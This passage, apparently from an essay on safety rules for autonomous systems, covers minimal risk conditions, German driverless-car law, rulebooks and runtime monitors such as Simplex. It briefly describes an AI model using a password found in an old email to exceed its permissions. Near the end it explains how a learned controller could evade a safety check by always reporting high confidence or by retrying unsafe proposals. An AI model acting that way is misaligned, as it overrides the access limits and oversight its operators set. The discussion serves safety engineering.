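Continued learning undermines a safety case to the extent that it depends on the part that is learning. If the robot's detection network keeps learning in the warehouse, the tests in the table go out of date, and the safety case loses its main evidence. If only the planner keeps learning, the damage is much smaller because the safety case never relied on the robot's route.

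The strict approach is to freeze the approved version and seek fresh approval for each significant change. That can be expensive even when the software stays the same. In Germany, the authorities approve both a driverless vehicle and the area in which it operates. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, asks in its position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that extending the area to adjoining streets should not require a new approval and amendments to all the documents every time. It wants a leaner procedure where the type of use and the safety concept stay the same. Its members would profit from that, but adding a few similar streets does seem a poor reason to repeat the whole approval, though the reason is stronger if one of those streets has a tram line.

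The US Food and Drug Administration allows a compromise for medical software. It can approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and why they will not make the device less safe. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, but changes outside the plan still need one. A plan for a sepsis adviser might let the manufacturer retrain it on newer patient records if the new version passes a fixed set of tests, but not add another drug.

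This works well for updates that a company prepares and releases. It works much less well for a system that adjusts itself after every patient or journey, because someone has to run the tests before a change takes effect.

### The minimal risk condition

A designer who tells a system to stop when it has no approved response must also specify how and where it should stop. The *minimal risk condition* is the stable state, usually a stop, that a system enters when it cannot continue safely.

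German legislators revised the law's definition of a "minimal risk condition" for autonomous cars. The original government bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), defined it as a state that gives the greatest possible safety to other road users and third parties. The transport committee's amendments, in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021), changed this to a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on, and added the car's passengers to the people whose safety counts.

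Stopping a factory press can be as simple as cutting the power, but a car on a motorway has to keep driving for a while to stop safely. According to the memorandum attached to the Bundestag bill, the car should take the next available place to stop rather than brake hard, and its behaviour should depend on how serious the fault is. So the car may need to change lanes and find a gap when one of its sensors has failed. Burton and colleagues note that, because no driver can take over, the specification has to cover what the car does even when it can't reach a completely safe state. An engineer who wants a car to stop whenever it meets something unspecified therefore still has to specify and test a lot of difficult driving.

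### The German rule on breaking traffic law

Germany's Road Traffic Act adopts a version of this position. Under section 1e, a driverless vehicle must put itself into a minimal risk condition if it could continue only by breaking traffic law. It must then propose manoeuvres to a human Technical Supervisor and send the data needed to judge them. If the supervisor approves a manoeuvre, the vehicle carries it out by itself. These provisions took effect on 28 July 2021, according to the law firm Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving*.

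The supervisor may look after several cars and does not watch each one continuously. The original bill required the supervisor to release a proposed manoeuvre as soon as the data allowed an assessment, which made approval almost automatic. The Bundestag committee changed this so that the supervisor must first assess the manoeuvre and may release it only if it does not endanger traffic safety. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the car must not carry it out and must return to its minimal risk condition.

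The memorandum to the Bundestag bill describes a case almost identical to that of the stalled van, in which an obstacle blocks one lane of a two-lane road with a solid line. Human drivers go round it one after another, watching for oncoming traffic and making allowances for each other. The government expected early driverless cars would not always manage this. The memorandum's other examples are a traffic light stuck on red and a crashed car that others can pass only by using the opposite lane.

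According to the memorandum, the supervisor approves manoeuvres that would break a rule in the abstract but are permissible in the actual situation. The law thus has a person decide whether the rule really forbids the manoeuvre, without allowing anyone to break traffic rules. How often a car needs this approval depends on how well the manufacturer has encoded the law. A car programmed with only the written regulation would stop behind every parked lorry, although the German courts' exception for parked vehicles would let it continue lawfully.

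Although the law is built around stopping, the procedure does not apply to sudden disturbances, which the car must handle alone. If a child runs into the road, nobody has time to look at a proposal. For these cases the law sets general priorities: the car must try to avoid and reduce harm, put human life above other interests, and not weigh one person's life against another's by characteristics such as age or sex. The government considered detailed rules for individual dilemmas but rejected them because any list would have gaps.

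German law reduces the number of such decisions by restricting where the cars may go. If a car cannot follow the traffic rules at some place, that place cannot be part of its approved operating area. The memorandum suggests that level crossings without barriers might have to be excluded.

### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft has proposed a similar rule for general-purpose AI models, which increasingly carry out computer tasks by themselves. In September 2026 it published Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* as a draft for public consultation. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI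 under human control* (2026) links the draft to growing concern in the industry about control over future systems.

Suppose someone asks a model to update a customer database and the model finds that it lacks permission. Under the code, it should report that it could not do the job rather than log in with a password it found in an old email, even if the person would probably have approved of this.

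Stopping usually does less harm here than on a road, where a stopped car can block an ambulance. It can still do damage if the model stops halfway through a database update and leaves only some of the records changed. The model then needs something like a car's minimal risk condition, such as restoring the old records before it reports failure. How well the rule works in practice is unknown. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

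### What stopping costs

On the night of 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo robotaxis got stuck in the Presidio, a park in San Francisco, after the holiday fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that the cars were caught in heavy traffic and that some ran out of power and needed a tow. No injuries were reported. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie contacted the state about Waymo cars making the congestion worse.

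Uber sent a letter blaming Waymo for several obstructions, but Uber competes with Waymo and had an interest in blaming it. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) lists other causes, including a larger crowd than expected and the number of private cars.

The incident is only indirect evidence against the second position, because traffic and lost power stranded the cars, not a rule telling them to stop. But it suggests what happens when many driverless cars cannot continue. An empty robotaxi blocking a junction has to wait for somebody to come, whereas a human driver could push the car to the kerb or wave others past. A rule about stopping also does not help when a car fails to detect a reason to stop. ABC7 reports that one Waymo car carrying passengers drove over a lit firework.

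Standing still can also endanger the people inside. Barmann's article on the mayor's complaint describes a passenger whom vandals left "helpless and in grave danger" in a Waymo car. A stationary car with its hazard lights on would have been a poor refuge for that passenger. The men who gathered in Piper Alpha's accommodation block were also in danger in a place that the procedure treated as safe.

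People who favour stopping can reply that it usually causes delay, whereas a misjudged overtaking manoeuvre can kill someone. They can add that the restrictions need not be permanent. Burton and colleagues expect engineers to relax such limits gradually as they collect evidence. If cars keep getting stuck behind delivery vans, the developer can specify a way of passing them, test it, and have it approved before the cars use it.

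The strength of this reply depends on how much delay stopping causes and how often passing the van would go wrong. Suppose a stopped car delays 30 people by ten minutes each, five hours in total, and passing would go wrong once in a million attempts. If the car stopped every time, people would lose five million hours, or about 570 years, for each crash avoided. Few people would accept that, especially as most crashes kill nobody. If passing goes wrong once in 10,000 attempts, the delay falls to less than six years per crash avoided, and stopping looks much more sensible. For a manoeuvre that nobody has specified or tested, nobody knows which figure is closer. That uncertainty is the best argument for waiting, but it is also a reason to run the tests soon, since every month of waiting adds to the delay.

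The reply is less convincing when one cause stops many cars at once. German law requires a driverless car to enter its minimal risk condition if its radio link fails. Under the Bundestag memorandum, connections should be redundant, so that losing one does not cut the car off. But a failure of every network in a district would still stop all the cars there together, and the supervisors would have no way to release them. In functional safety, the mass stop can be treated as a separate hazard. The operator would then have to specify a response and test it before the authorities approved the fleet. The response might be to have cars clear the main roads before they halt and to keep enough staff nearby to move the rest.

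## The case for ranking the rules so that exceptions are explicit

The third position is that designers should decide in advance which rules take priority over others. A driverless car that crosses a solid line to avoid a child is then obeying a higher rule rather than improvising, and it doesn't have to stop and ask first. Supporters think a written ranking can account for most apparent rule-breaking, and that other people can read and criticise the ranking before any car uses it.

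The law already contains part of such a ranking. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, treat driving as a social contract whose terms include court decisions and general legal principles as well as the traffic code. They hold that a car that keeps to this contract has also met its ethical duties, so developers don't need to invent an ethics for it.

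### The necessity defence

The most relevant legal principle is necessity. A defendant who pleads necessity admits the offence but argues that breaking the law was the only reasonable way to prevent a greater harm.

Florida's standard jury instructions set six conditions for the necessity defence. The defendant must have reasonably believed there was an emergency and must not have caused it on purpose. The emergency must have threatened significant harm to someone, and the harm must have been imminent. The defendant must have had no other reasonable way to avoid the harm, and must have broken the law in order to avoid it. The harm avoided must also outweigh the harm done. A car that swerves over a solid line to miss a pedestrian could meet these conditions, but not one that crosses the line to save its passenger ten minutes. If the car created the danger, the defence may fail in court, but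 D'Amato and colleagues still want the car to avoid the pedestrian.

They also cite a Californian case on reckless driving, *People v. Morris* (1987), and quote the court's remark that nobody should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". Ronald Morris rode his motorcycle recklessly because, he said, he believed his girlfriend was having a miscarriage at home. The Appellate Division of the Superior Court of California upheld his conviction and held that he had no right to have the jury consider a necessity defence, since he could have telephoned for help. The court made the remark about bleeding to death as an aside about medical emergencies inside the vehicle.

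The misreading weakens the argument only slightly, because Morris lost on the ground that he had a lawful alternative, and D'Amato and colleagues also allow an exception only when there is none. For a car, the lawful alternative is usually to brake, so it may swerve across the line only when braking is not enough. *Leming v. Texas* (2016) supports their argument more directly. The court said that drivers commit no offence by leaving their lane to some degree if this is a prudent way to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist. But the decision is binding only in Texas, and few traffic offences reach an appeal court.

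### Three ordered duties

D'Amato and colleagues turn this law into three duties. The first is a duty of care to every road user, which the car may not breach toward one person to get out of a conflict with another. The second is to avoid harm, and the car may break the traffic code to do so if a collision is imminent, no lawful action would avoid it, and obeying the code would do more harm than breaking it. The third is to follow the code. Where the code is vague, with phrases such as "when safe to do so", the car may interpret it in favour of keeping traffic moving, as long as the risk stays reasonable.

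A computer needs distances to apply these duties. The *duty of care envelope* is the smallest acceptable gap between the car and another road user, and it varies with speed, road surface and the kind of road user. The *collision envelope* lies close to the car's body, with a margin for sensor error. When the planning software predicts that someone will enter the collision envelope, it treats a collision as imminent.

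It then looks first for a path that avoids the collision, keeps the proper distance from everyone and obeys the code. If there isn't one, it accepts less than the proper distance from the person about to be hit. If that fails, it considers paths that break the code, provided it keeps its distance from everyone else and can return to lawful driving, or reach a safe state, by the end of the manoeuvre. As a last resort, it brakes and steers as hard as it can without endangering anyone new.

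Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the car on a road with a double yellow line, too close for braking to prevent a collision. If the opposite lane is empty, the car crosses the line, passes the pedestrian and returns. If another car is coming, the first car stays in its lane and brakes to make the collision with the pedestrian as mild as possible.

The car never weighs one person's life against another's. D'Amato and colleagues point out that cars cannot reliably predict how badly a collision several seconds away would hurt anyone, so such a comparison would be guesswork. But they count every collision as harm regardless of severity, and the duty of care also covers near misses, so the car must hit the pedestrian even if swerving would only force the oncoming driver to brake hard. They concede that their principles do not guarantee the best outcome, and that too large an envelope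 can rule out a workable escape.

Nobody is about to collide with the stalled van, so the second duty does not allow the car to break the code. If the local code lets drivers cross the line to get round an "obstruction", the car may treat the van as one and pass. California makes no such exception for a double yellow line, so there the car has to wait while the developer asks regulators to change the rule.

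### How a rulebook compares two paths

A self-driving car must often choose among many paths that each break some rule slightly. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a mathematical method for making this choice. They used it on nuTonomy's cars.

In a *rulebook*, each rule r is a function that gives every possible outcome x a number r(x), which is zero if the outcome complies and grows with the severity of the violation. Each rule has its own measure of violation, such as metres outside the lane. The rulebook also contains a *preorder*, a consistent order of priority that doesn't have to rank every pair of rules. One rule can outrank another, or they can be equal, or they can be incomparable, as rules against harming property and harming animals might be.

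Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if:

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

For x to be at least as good as y, it may do worse on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. x is strictly better if y is not also at least as good as x. A rulebook that ranks safety above comfort therefore never lets a gain in comfort outweigh a risk to a pedestrian. An ethical goal function could in principle let a large enough gain in comfort outweigh a small risk, because it adds everything into one score.

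### Allowing for uncertainty

This comparison works on outcomes, but a car has to choose its path before it knows whether a pedestrian will step out. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, replaces each rule with a version that scores a planned path τ:

r<sub>risk</sub>(τ) = max{ρ(r<sub>τ</sub>) − γ, 0}

Here r<sub>τ</sub> is the violation that the path would cause, which is uncertain. The *risk measure* ρ summarizes it as one number. This might be the average violation, the worst possible one, or the *value at risk*, a level that the violation has, say, a 99% chance of not exceeding. The threshold γ is the amount of risk that the designer accepts. All paths with risk below γ score zero on that rule, so the car can choose between them using less important rules. Without a threshold, the car would choose a path that did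 worse on every other rule to reduce its most important risk even slightly.

Wongpiromsarn illustrates this with an example inspired by an accident in Romania. A person had fallen in front of a Tesla, which steered round them into the opposite lane and hit an oncoming vehicle. In the example, a car travels at 15 metres per second towards a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Whatever the car does, there is a 0.1% chance that one of them will step out. Slowing at all adds a 0.9% chance, because someone may take it as an invitation to cross, and braking harder than 3 metres per second squared adds another 1%.

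The collision rule measures a violation by the square of the impact speed. It outranks lane keeping, which outranks both traffic flow and passenger comfort. Traffic flow and comfort are not ranked against each other.

| Path | Chance that someone steps out | Collision violation if they do | Average collision violation | Other violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed and lane | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | None |
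| Slow gently (1 m/s²) | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | Flow 1.77 |
| Brake to a stop (4.5 m/s²) | 2% | 0 | 0 | Flow 15, comfort 12.25 |
| Keep speed, move 1 metre out of lane | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | Lane 1 |

Slowing gently has the highest average collision violation, even though it looks like the cautious choice. It lowers the impact speed only from 15 to about 13 metres per second, and it makes someone ten times as likely to step out.

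The same order of rules can produce any of the four paths, depending on the risk measure and the thresholds. If the designer accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car carries on as before. With a lower limit, the car moves over if the lane-keeping threshold allows a full metre, and brakes to a stop if it doesn't. Slowing gently can also be best if the designer considers only the worst case, accepts a violation of 200 there and is strict about lane keeping.

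The 0.1% figure is not negligible, because a car that passed ten such groups a day without reacting would hit somebody about once every hundred days. Wongpiromsarn chose the probabilities for illustration, and a real car would have to estimate them. The example also omits the oncoming car that the Tesla hit. The rules of D'Amato and colleagues would have forbidden that swerve with an oncoming car in view, but the four rules in this example cannot account for the danger to other drivers.

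### Writing the exception into the rule

To handle the stalled van sensibly, the designer needs to write an exception into the rule against crossing the solid line, because ranking the rules isn't enough. If that rule outranks making progress, the car waits behind the van for as long as it's there. If progress ranks higher, the car passes the van but also crosses the line to overtake every slow cyclist.

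*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* describes how Manas and Paschke do this with a base rule and layers of exceptions, which they write in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over time. A simplified version for the van might read:

G(over the line → vehicle ahead has stalled ∧ opposite lane is clear)

G means "at every moment", the arrow means "only if", and ∧ means "and". A program can check any planned path against this statement. A variant called signal temporal logic also measures by how much a path passes or fails. If the exception required 100 metres of clear road and the car had 80, the path would fail by 20 metres.

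Traffic law often doesn't specify numbers like the 100 metres, so someone has to choose them. For the German duty to keep a "sufficient distance", Maierhofer's group worked with legal experts and used court decisions and the rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speedometer reading. Other engineers derive thresholds from how people actually drive, or allow 5% over the speed limit to match enforcement. The survey treats all of these as ways to make rules usable, but they differ in authority, because courts have backed the first kind of number while the others partly reflect drivers' habits.

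### Agreement with human judgement

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 driving rules as functions, the largest such collection so far. There are more than 10<sup>35</sup> ways to order 19 rules, so they sorted the rules into seven groups and ranked the groups. Preventing collisions comes first, followed by keeping to the road layout, keeping a safe distance, being predictable to others, and taking precautions. Progress and comfort come last.

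Chang and colleagues then compared the ranking with a dataset in which people had chosen between pairs of paths in 92 scenarios. The ranking picked the path that people preferred 80.9% of the time. A conventional learned model, trained on the people's choices, reached 82.3%, and a typical participant agreed with the group about 84% of the time. This is a good result for a ranking that nobody had fitted to the data. But limitations of the dataset forced them to leave out progress and comfort, so the test is poor evidence about the stalled van, where progress conflicts with the line.

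People also seem to use different rankings in different situations. When Chang and colleagues tuned the order of the groups separately for each scenario, agreement rose to about 86%, although some of that gain probably comes from tuning and testing on the same choices. In one scenario, several pedestrians walked close to the car. Under the default ranking, the car should change lanes to keep a safe distance, but most people preferred it to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem.

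Small changes in wording also matter. The standard version of one rule counts the car as on the wrong side of the road if any part of it crosses over. When Chang and colleagues changed the rule to apply only if the car's centre crosses over, the preferred path changed in 69 comparisons.

### Ranking rules at driving speed

A strict ranking is slow to apply, because the software has to find the safest paths first, then the most lawful of those, and so on down the list. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster planner, developed at a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, that sorts the rules into four levels and solves a single problem ten times a second. The planner squares each violation and multiplies the result by 100 million for safety, 100,000 for traffic regulations, 100 for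 comfort, or 1 for efficiency.

These weights only approximate a ranking, since a large enough gain at a lower level can still outweigh a small safety violation. Encroaching ten centimetres on the safety margin at the road's edge incurs a penalty of one million, the same as exceeding the speed limit by about 3.2 metres per second. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge that the planner is biased towards the intended order but is not guaranteed to follow it.

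In 150 simulated scenarios based on Waymo recordings, with computing time limited to 100 milliseconds per decision, the planner typically took 28 milliseconds and never more than 104. Its average compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules was 0.04 percentage points below that of the recorded human drivers. The ranking helped, since the shortfall grew to 0.91 points when all four levels had the same weight.

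Despite the average, the planner did worse than the human drivers on some rules. It left the drivable surface more often than they did, although staying on it was among its highest priorities. It did better on following distance, which was among its lowest. This is partly because the human drivers had never left the drivable surface, so the planner could not improve on that. A bigger limitation is that the planner had no separate term for 12 of the 25 rules in the evaluation, including those on stop signs and pedestrian crossings.

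### Who sets the order

D'Amato and colleagues leave the ranking of the rules to legislators and courts, and want developers who dislike a rule to raise it with regulators. Wongpiromsarn suggests that a regulator could write the rulebook and designers could then add a risk measure and threshold to each rule. But in the pedestrian example, the risk measures and thresholds determined which of the four paths the car took. A regulator that approved only the ranking would let the manufacturer decide how much danger to pedestrians is acceptable.

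Designers could also learn the order from people's choices, as Chang and colleagues did for separate scenarios. This shows which paths people prefer when they compare them on a screen, but they may not accept the same preferences as law. It also gives no weight to minorities, such as the disabled people some respondents to the British consultation worried about.

An explicit ranking of rules is easier to challenge than an implicit one. Chang and colleagues describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, in effect ranking comfort above staying on its own side of the road. If the car learned this from human drivers, perhaps nobody at the company chose that ranking. If it had been written in a rulebook, a regulator could have seen it and objected before the car acted on it.

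### Correct rules and false facts

An exception is only as reliable as the information that triggers it. If the car's network mistakes a van waiting in a queue for a stalled one, the rule works as its author intended, but the car still crosses illegally. The car's log also records the exception as justified, so investigators would need the original camera images to discover the error. The test by Hajieghrary and colleagues could not reveal this kind of failure because the simulator gave the planner the true position of everything around the car.

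A later paper, *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026), counts sensing errors as part of the uncertainty that a risk measure has to cover. Suppose the network wrongly classifies the opposite lane as clear once in 1,000 times, and one such error in ten leads to a crash. Crossing then carries a crash risk of one in 10,000. If the designer accepts a risk of at most one in 100,000, the car waits even when the network classifies the lane as clear.

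This is an improvement, but it requires someone to know the error rate for that kind of road in that kind of light. The algorithm in the paper also needs a known limit on how quickly the risk can change as the car's behaviour changes. Wongpiromsarn has tried the algorithm on an artificial benchmark and a simulated motorway merge.

### Whether the exceptions ever end

The German courts have 16 norms on the solid line alone, which suggests that a full list of exceptions would be long. According to the 2025 survey, most researchers have encoded only part of a traffic code, such as the rules for motorways. Checking how the rules interact is harder still, because the number of combinations soon becomes too large for a computer to work through.

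A rulebook partly avoids this problem because it ranks outcomes, so its designers don't have to list every situation in advance. If the stalled van starts to roll back towards the car, a car with a rulebook that forbids collisions can compare reversing with staying put. If there is a cyclist behind the car and the rulebook ranks protecting cyclists above protecting vehicles, the car will stay put and let the van bump into it.

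However, a rulebook can still be applied when it lacks a rule that matters. In the scenario where pedestrians walked up to the car, no rule took account of who had caused the lack of space, so the manoeuvre that ranked highest was a lane change that most people disliked. Chang and colleagues suggest separating violations that the car causes from those that other people cause. That would fix this case, but only after someone had noticed the problem. Until then, a car using the ranking would keep changing lanes in that situation.

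## The case for an independent safety check on a learned controller

Under the fourth position, a learned controller may choose any action, including crossing the solid line to pass the stalled van, but a second component checks each action before the car carries it out and can override it. This doesn't require anyone to predict or rank what the controller might do. The second component is much simpler than the controller, so engineers can verify it thoroughly. They call this arrangement *runtime assurance* because the checking happens while the system is running.

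An independent check avoids the need to prove that the learned controller itself is safe. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, consider such proofs impractical for large neural networks, because the proofs become too big and nobody can completely specify how the network should behave. They would keep formal proof for the parts of a system whose correct behaviour can be specified. The warehouse robot's safety case likewise relied on the speed limit and the brakes, not on the route planner.

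### The Simplex design

Simplex, the standard design for runtime assurance, dates from the 1990s, when engineers wanted to upgrade control software safely while a system was running. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version for a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path along a pavement.

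Twenty times a second, the learned controller proposes a speed and a rate of turn. A *monitor* predicts the position and heading the proposal would give the robot. It then looks up whether a *verified fallback*, a simple steering program, could bring the robot back to the path from there without breaking the one-metre limit. If so, the robot carries out the proposal. Otherwise, the fallback steers until the robot is close to the path and roughly aligned with it, and the learned controller resumes.

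The switching condition is the hardest part to get right. If the monitor waited until the robot was a metre off the path, it would act too late, because a robot heading outwards needs time to turn. The switch therefore depends on the *region of attraction*, the set of positions and headings from which the fallback can recover. This region can include a robot 70 centimetres off the path that is turning back but exclude one 50 centimetres off that is heading away.

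Jäger and colleagues calculate the region before the robot goes into use. Their program divides the possible positions and headings into cells and works out bounds on every route the robot could take from each cell under the fallback's control. It accepts a cell if all those routes stay within the limit and end in a small area around the path. It splits any cell that fails and tests the pieces. The calculation took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the fallback, but a check during operation takes only 0.03 milliseconds on average.

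If engineers underestimate the region from which the fallback can recover, the fallback interrupts safe manoeuvres. Overestimating the region means the robot can end up somewhere the fallback can't recover from. Jäger and colleagues give the learned controller more freedom by considering only the bends just ahead, rather than every bend the robot might meet. They also use two fallbacks, a slow one that can recover from more positions and a fast one that returns the robot to the path sooner.

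### Shielding and control barrier functions

Simplex replaces the learned controller for a while. Two related methods leave it in charge but restrict its choice of actions.

*Shielding* suits problems with a limited number of distinct situations. Suppose a warehouse robot and a forklift truck share a crossing. A program marks every situation in which they collide. It then marks every situation in which, whatever the robot does, the forklift could make a move that leads to a marked situation, and it repeats this step until it finds no more. The resulting table lists, for each unmarked situation, the actions that can't lead to a marked one. The learned controller picks from that list, so the robot brakes while there is still room to stop. Engineers can also use the shield during training, so the robot can learn without hitting forklifts.

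For a car, whose position and speed vary continuously, such a table would be enormous. A *control barrier function* replaces it with a formula. Engineers choose a function h(x) of the system's state x that is positive in the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The controller may take any action that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α · h(x)

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under that action and α is a positive constant. In words, the system may approach the edge of the safe region, but it must approach more slowly the closer it gets, and at the edge it may go no further.

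Suppose a robot is driving straight towards the edge of a loading dock, h is its distance from the edge in metres, and α is 0.5 per second. The distance shrinks at the robot's speed, so the inequality limits the speed in metres per second to half the distance. At 4 metres the limit is 2 metres per second, which doesn't affect a robot with a top speed of 1.5. At 2 metres the limit is 1 metre per second, so if the learned controller proposes 1.5, a filter reduces it to 1, the smallest change that satisfies the inequality.

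This example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. Jäger and colleagues note that finding a valid barrier function for a system with complicated motion and limited brakes is still an open problem. The filter must also solve an optimisation problem at every step, and it may not finish in time, or no action may qualify. Near the edge of the safe region, small fluctuations can turn the restriction on and off rapidly, which makes the machine jerk and wears out its motors. Mixing the commands of the learned controller and the fallback would be smoother, but they can cancel out. If one steers left round a post and the other steers right, the mixture may drive the machine straight into it.

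### A safe following distance

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) is a set of formulas for checking a car's driving. Engineers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published it in 2017. One formula gives the distance a car needs to avoid hitting the car ahead if that car suddenly brakes as hard as it can:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the following car and w is the speed of the leading car. The following car takes time ρ to react, and in the worst case it accelerates at rate a during that time. It then brakes gently, at rate b, while the leading car brakes hard, at rate B. The first three terms add up to the distance the following car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the leading car covers.

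Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 metres per second squared, and the braking rates are 4 and 8. Then d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

At 45 metres, the monitor does not intervene. The learned controller may hold its speed or start to speed up, since the formula already allows for half a second of acceleration. If the leading car brakes as hard as it can, the following car still stops with 4.6 metres to spare.

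At 38 metres, the monitor overrides the learned controller and the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared or more. If the leading car keeps its speed, the following car only has to slow to about 19.6 metres per second for 38 metres to be enough, and the learned controller can then resume. Without the override, the worst case would be a collision at about 4.4 metres per second, or 16 kilometres per hour.

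The result depends heavily on the braking rates. If the designer assumes that the following car will also brake at 8 metres per second squared, the required distance drops to about 13 metres, although braking that hard makes the car more likely to be hit from behind. The German rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading in metres, gives 36 metres at this speed. A car following at exactly that distance would trigger the override at the original settings.

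### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force already uses an automatic override to keep fighter pilots from flying into the ground. Pilots may black out during a tight turn, become disoriented, or focus so hard on a target that they don't notice the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into terrain. The company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA. The system predicts the aircraft's path from navigation and performance data and compares it with a stored terrain map. According to Edwards AFB, where test pilots flew the system, recovery begins the instant the predicted path touches the terrain. The autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the terrain.

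The system is not learned. It follows a fixed calculation and performs a fixed manoeuvre, and the controller it overrides is a human pilot.

By the most recent count, the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in 2014. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave these figures in December 2026 while announcing a sale to Israel, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports that the system has also saved three F-22s. The F-16 figure may be out of date, because Lockheed Martin gives the same one on a web page that refers to June 2019 as a future date. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths of this kind, but the laboratory is assessing its own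 work.

Even so, a fixed check has evidently saved people whose decisions nobody could have specified in advance. In one case, a student pilot passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system rolled the wings level before he came round and pulled up harder.

Avoiding collisions is harder for a car than avoiding the ground is for an aircraft. The ground doesn't move, the aircraft carries a map of it, and pulling up is nearly always safe. In traffic, other vehicles move and there is no equivalent manoeuvre. The pilot can also override the aircraft's system, whereas a learned controller under Simplex must not be able to override the monitor.

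### A learned controller on a physical robot

Jäger and colleagues first tested their version of Simplex in 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations of motion as their safety calculations. In each run, they reversed the main controller's steering commands for three seconds, and the monitor checked one step (0.05 seconds) ahead. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path, which was within the limit.

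When they repeated the fault on the physical robot, the one-step check failed badly, and in one test the robot ended up more than 11 metres off the path. The equations left out wheel slip and motor delays, among other things. Looking further ahead helped because the fallback took over sooner. At ten steps with both fallbacks, the robot broke the limit three times, by up to 11 centimetres. At 15 steps, it stayed within 0.7 metres of the path in every test.

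The researchers then tried a learned controller, a neural network trained to imitate a person driving the robot. They set the monitor to look 12 steps ahead and ran the robot three times on an urban test track. Its largest deviations were 0.37, 0.39 and 0.41 metres. The fallback took over about once per run, for 1.05 seconds at most. These figures exclude the start and end of the track, where jumps in the planned path triggered extra interventions.

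Three runs are not many, and the network drove well enough that the monitor had little to prevent. The reported fault tests also cover 10 and 15 steps but not 12. More fundamentally, the researchers chose 12 steps by trial and error, after the one-step check that had worked in matched simulation failed on the real robot. The evidence that the robot is safe therefore comes largely from testing, as it would for a robot without a verified fallback. Jäger and colleagues want to include wheel slip and motor delays in the original calculations, so that the proof applies to the physical robot.

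### Replacing the controller without a new safety case

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when a developer can replace a learned controller but keep the safety case. They show that, under certain conditions,

chance of a violation ≤ Γ + Σε + η

Γ is the chance that the system's estimate of its own situation is wrong at some point in the journey. Σε is the sum, over all steps, of the chance that the check approves an action it should have ruled out given that estimate. η is the remaining chance that the design-time safety argument fails, for instance because the fallback doesn't work as expected. If the check is a fixed, deterministic calculation, engineers can design it so that ε is zero.

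Suppose Γ and η are each one in 10,000 per journey and ε is zero. The chance of a violation is then at most two in 10,000, however good or bad the learned controller is. A bad controller makes the car slow, because the fallback keeps taking over. A car could even adjust its driving after every trip without invalidating its safety case, and the second position has the most trouble with this kind of change.

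The check works only if the learned controller has no other route to the brakes or steering and the check does not rely on what the controller reports about itself. Wan and colleagues give the example of a shortcut that skips the check whenever the controller reports high confidence, which a controller could exploit by always reporting high confidence. Repeated attempts also make a statistical test less reliable. If the test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe proposals and its errors are independent, a controller that keeps making unsafe proposals after each refusal has a 40% chance of getting one through within ten attempts and a 92% chance within 50.

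The figure for Γ must also hold for any controller. If engineers measured sensor errors while a cautious controller was driving, they can't assume the same error rate for a controller that drives faster in the rain.

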